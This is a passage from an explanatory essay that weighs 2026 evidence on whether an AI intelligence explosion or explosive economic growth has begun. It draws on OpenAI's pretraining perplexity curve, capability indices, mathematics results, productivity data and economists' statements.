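The same problem affects how people interpret the latest figures, because AI capability and economic output currently give very different impressions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to use perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

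Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity, measured on OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

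This could be the start of an intelligence explosion, but a more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. The logarithm fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the whole four years, so a company that fell behind that pace and then caught up could produce a similar bend. If OpenAI is catching up, its progress should slow once it has used its stored-up ideas, whereas self-sustaining acceleration should continue.

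The measurements may also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test data were limited. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. He also points out that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable in practice, mostly because of what OpenAI did after pretraining.

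Perplexity misses the effects of later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in reply to Pachocki and noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall.

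Broader measures of capability put the acceleration at a different time. Epoch AI, which compiles that index, found that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining was hardly improving. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI specifically, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. On this account, each company doubled its pace once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, and the two separate speed-ups can look like continuing acceleration across the industry.

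Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the measures may also disagree because models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that benefits little from writing out longer reasoning could improve a lot at predicting text without a matching rise in its test scores. METR describes this as a tentative research note.

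Mathematics gives a clearer picture of rapid change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), Binder (djbinder on LessWrong) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, so the pace was over 60 times the average for those years. This comparison, like others based on dates, doesn't require a scale of intelligence. But it measures what AI can do for mathematics, and doesn't directly show whether AI systems are improving each other. The pace on this list also can't last, since only 68 problems remain.

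| Evidence | What it means for an intelligence explosion | What it means for growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's perplexity falling seven times as fast | Could be an early stage, or one company catching up | Nothing yet |
| 32 of 100 famous problems solved in six months | Years of work compressed into months, but in mathematics instead of AI research | Almost nothing, because nobody sells theorems |
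| US productivity up 2.1% in a year | Little, because AI research could accelerate inside companies first | No explosive growth, though a slow Type I explosion remains possible |

An intelligence explosion may have begun by computer scientists' definitions, but nobody has shown that it has. Chan and colleagues require AI itself to sustain the acceleration, and the perplexity figures can't be used to separate AI's contribution from that of people and additional computing power. Explosive growth as economists define it has clearly not begun. Neither set of definitions helps predict how long output would take to respond if AI research were accelerating.

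That delay explains why reasonable people can react differently to the 2.1%. Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion has begun, and a 95% chance of ordinary productivity figures if it hasn't. The first thinks an explosion would quickly affect the economy, and gives ordinary figures only a 30% chance if one has begun. After seeing 2.1%, that person should lower the 50% to 24%. The second expects an explosion to stay inside AI companies for its first year or two, so that person thinks ordinary figures are 95% likely either way and should stay at 50%. Both reason correctly, and their estimates would move further apart if more ordinary figures followed.

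### Views that cross the professional line

Many economists now take the possibility of a rapid transformation seriously. On July 13, 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement they had organized. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it. The statement warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, counted more than 200 economists among the first signatories, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. By the time Forbes (2026) covered the statement, nearly 1,800 people had endorsed it.

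A transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution is close to what Christiano meant by a slow take-off. But the statement describes this only as something that "could" happen, and gives no growth rate or probability, so an economist could sign it and still expect growth of 2.5%. The statement is therefore consistent with the survey, in which economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged widely around a modest median. Korinek told Fortune that economists were "driving in the fog". The statement is stronger evidence that many economists think the risk is worth preparing for than that they have changed their central forecasts.

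Some computer scientists have moved in the other direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and think it will transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend on how fast people and organizations change. Kapoor and Narayanan had taken a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

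Kapoor and colleagues criticize two opposite mistakes. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and stop their analysis once they find a bottleneck. In medicine, for example, if AI finds promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, the trials will limit the benefit. They think researchers should then ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. This is a useful correction to economic models that represent bottlenecks as just a number, because people can choose to remove some bottlenecks. It also makes Kapoor and colleagues' own forecast less certain, since AI might help institutions change faster than they have in the past.

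One group of researchers takes recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They argue that most evaluations use tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest, and that AI's performance on open-ended work is falling further behind. In their first tests, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The group plans to repeat the tests with better models. If agents start to pass, this reason for doubting that AI can do AI research by itself will disappear, but clinical trials will still take as long as they do now.
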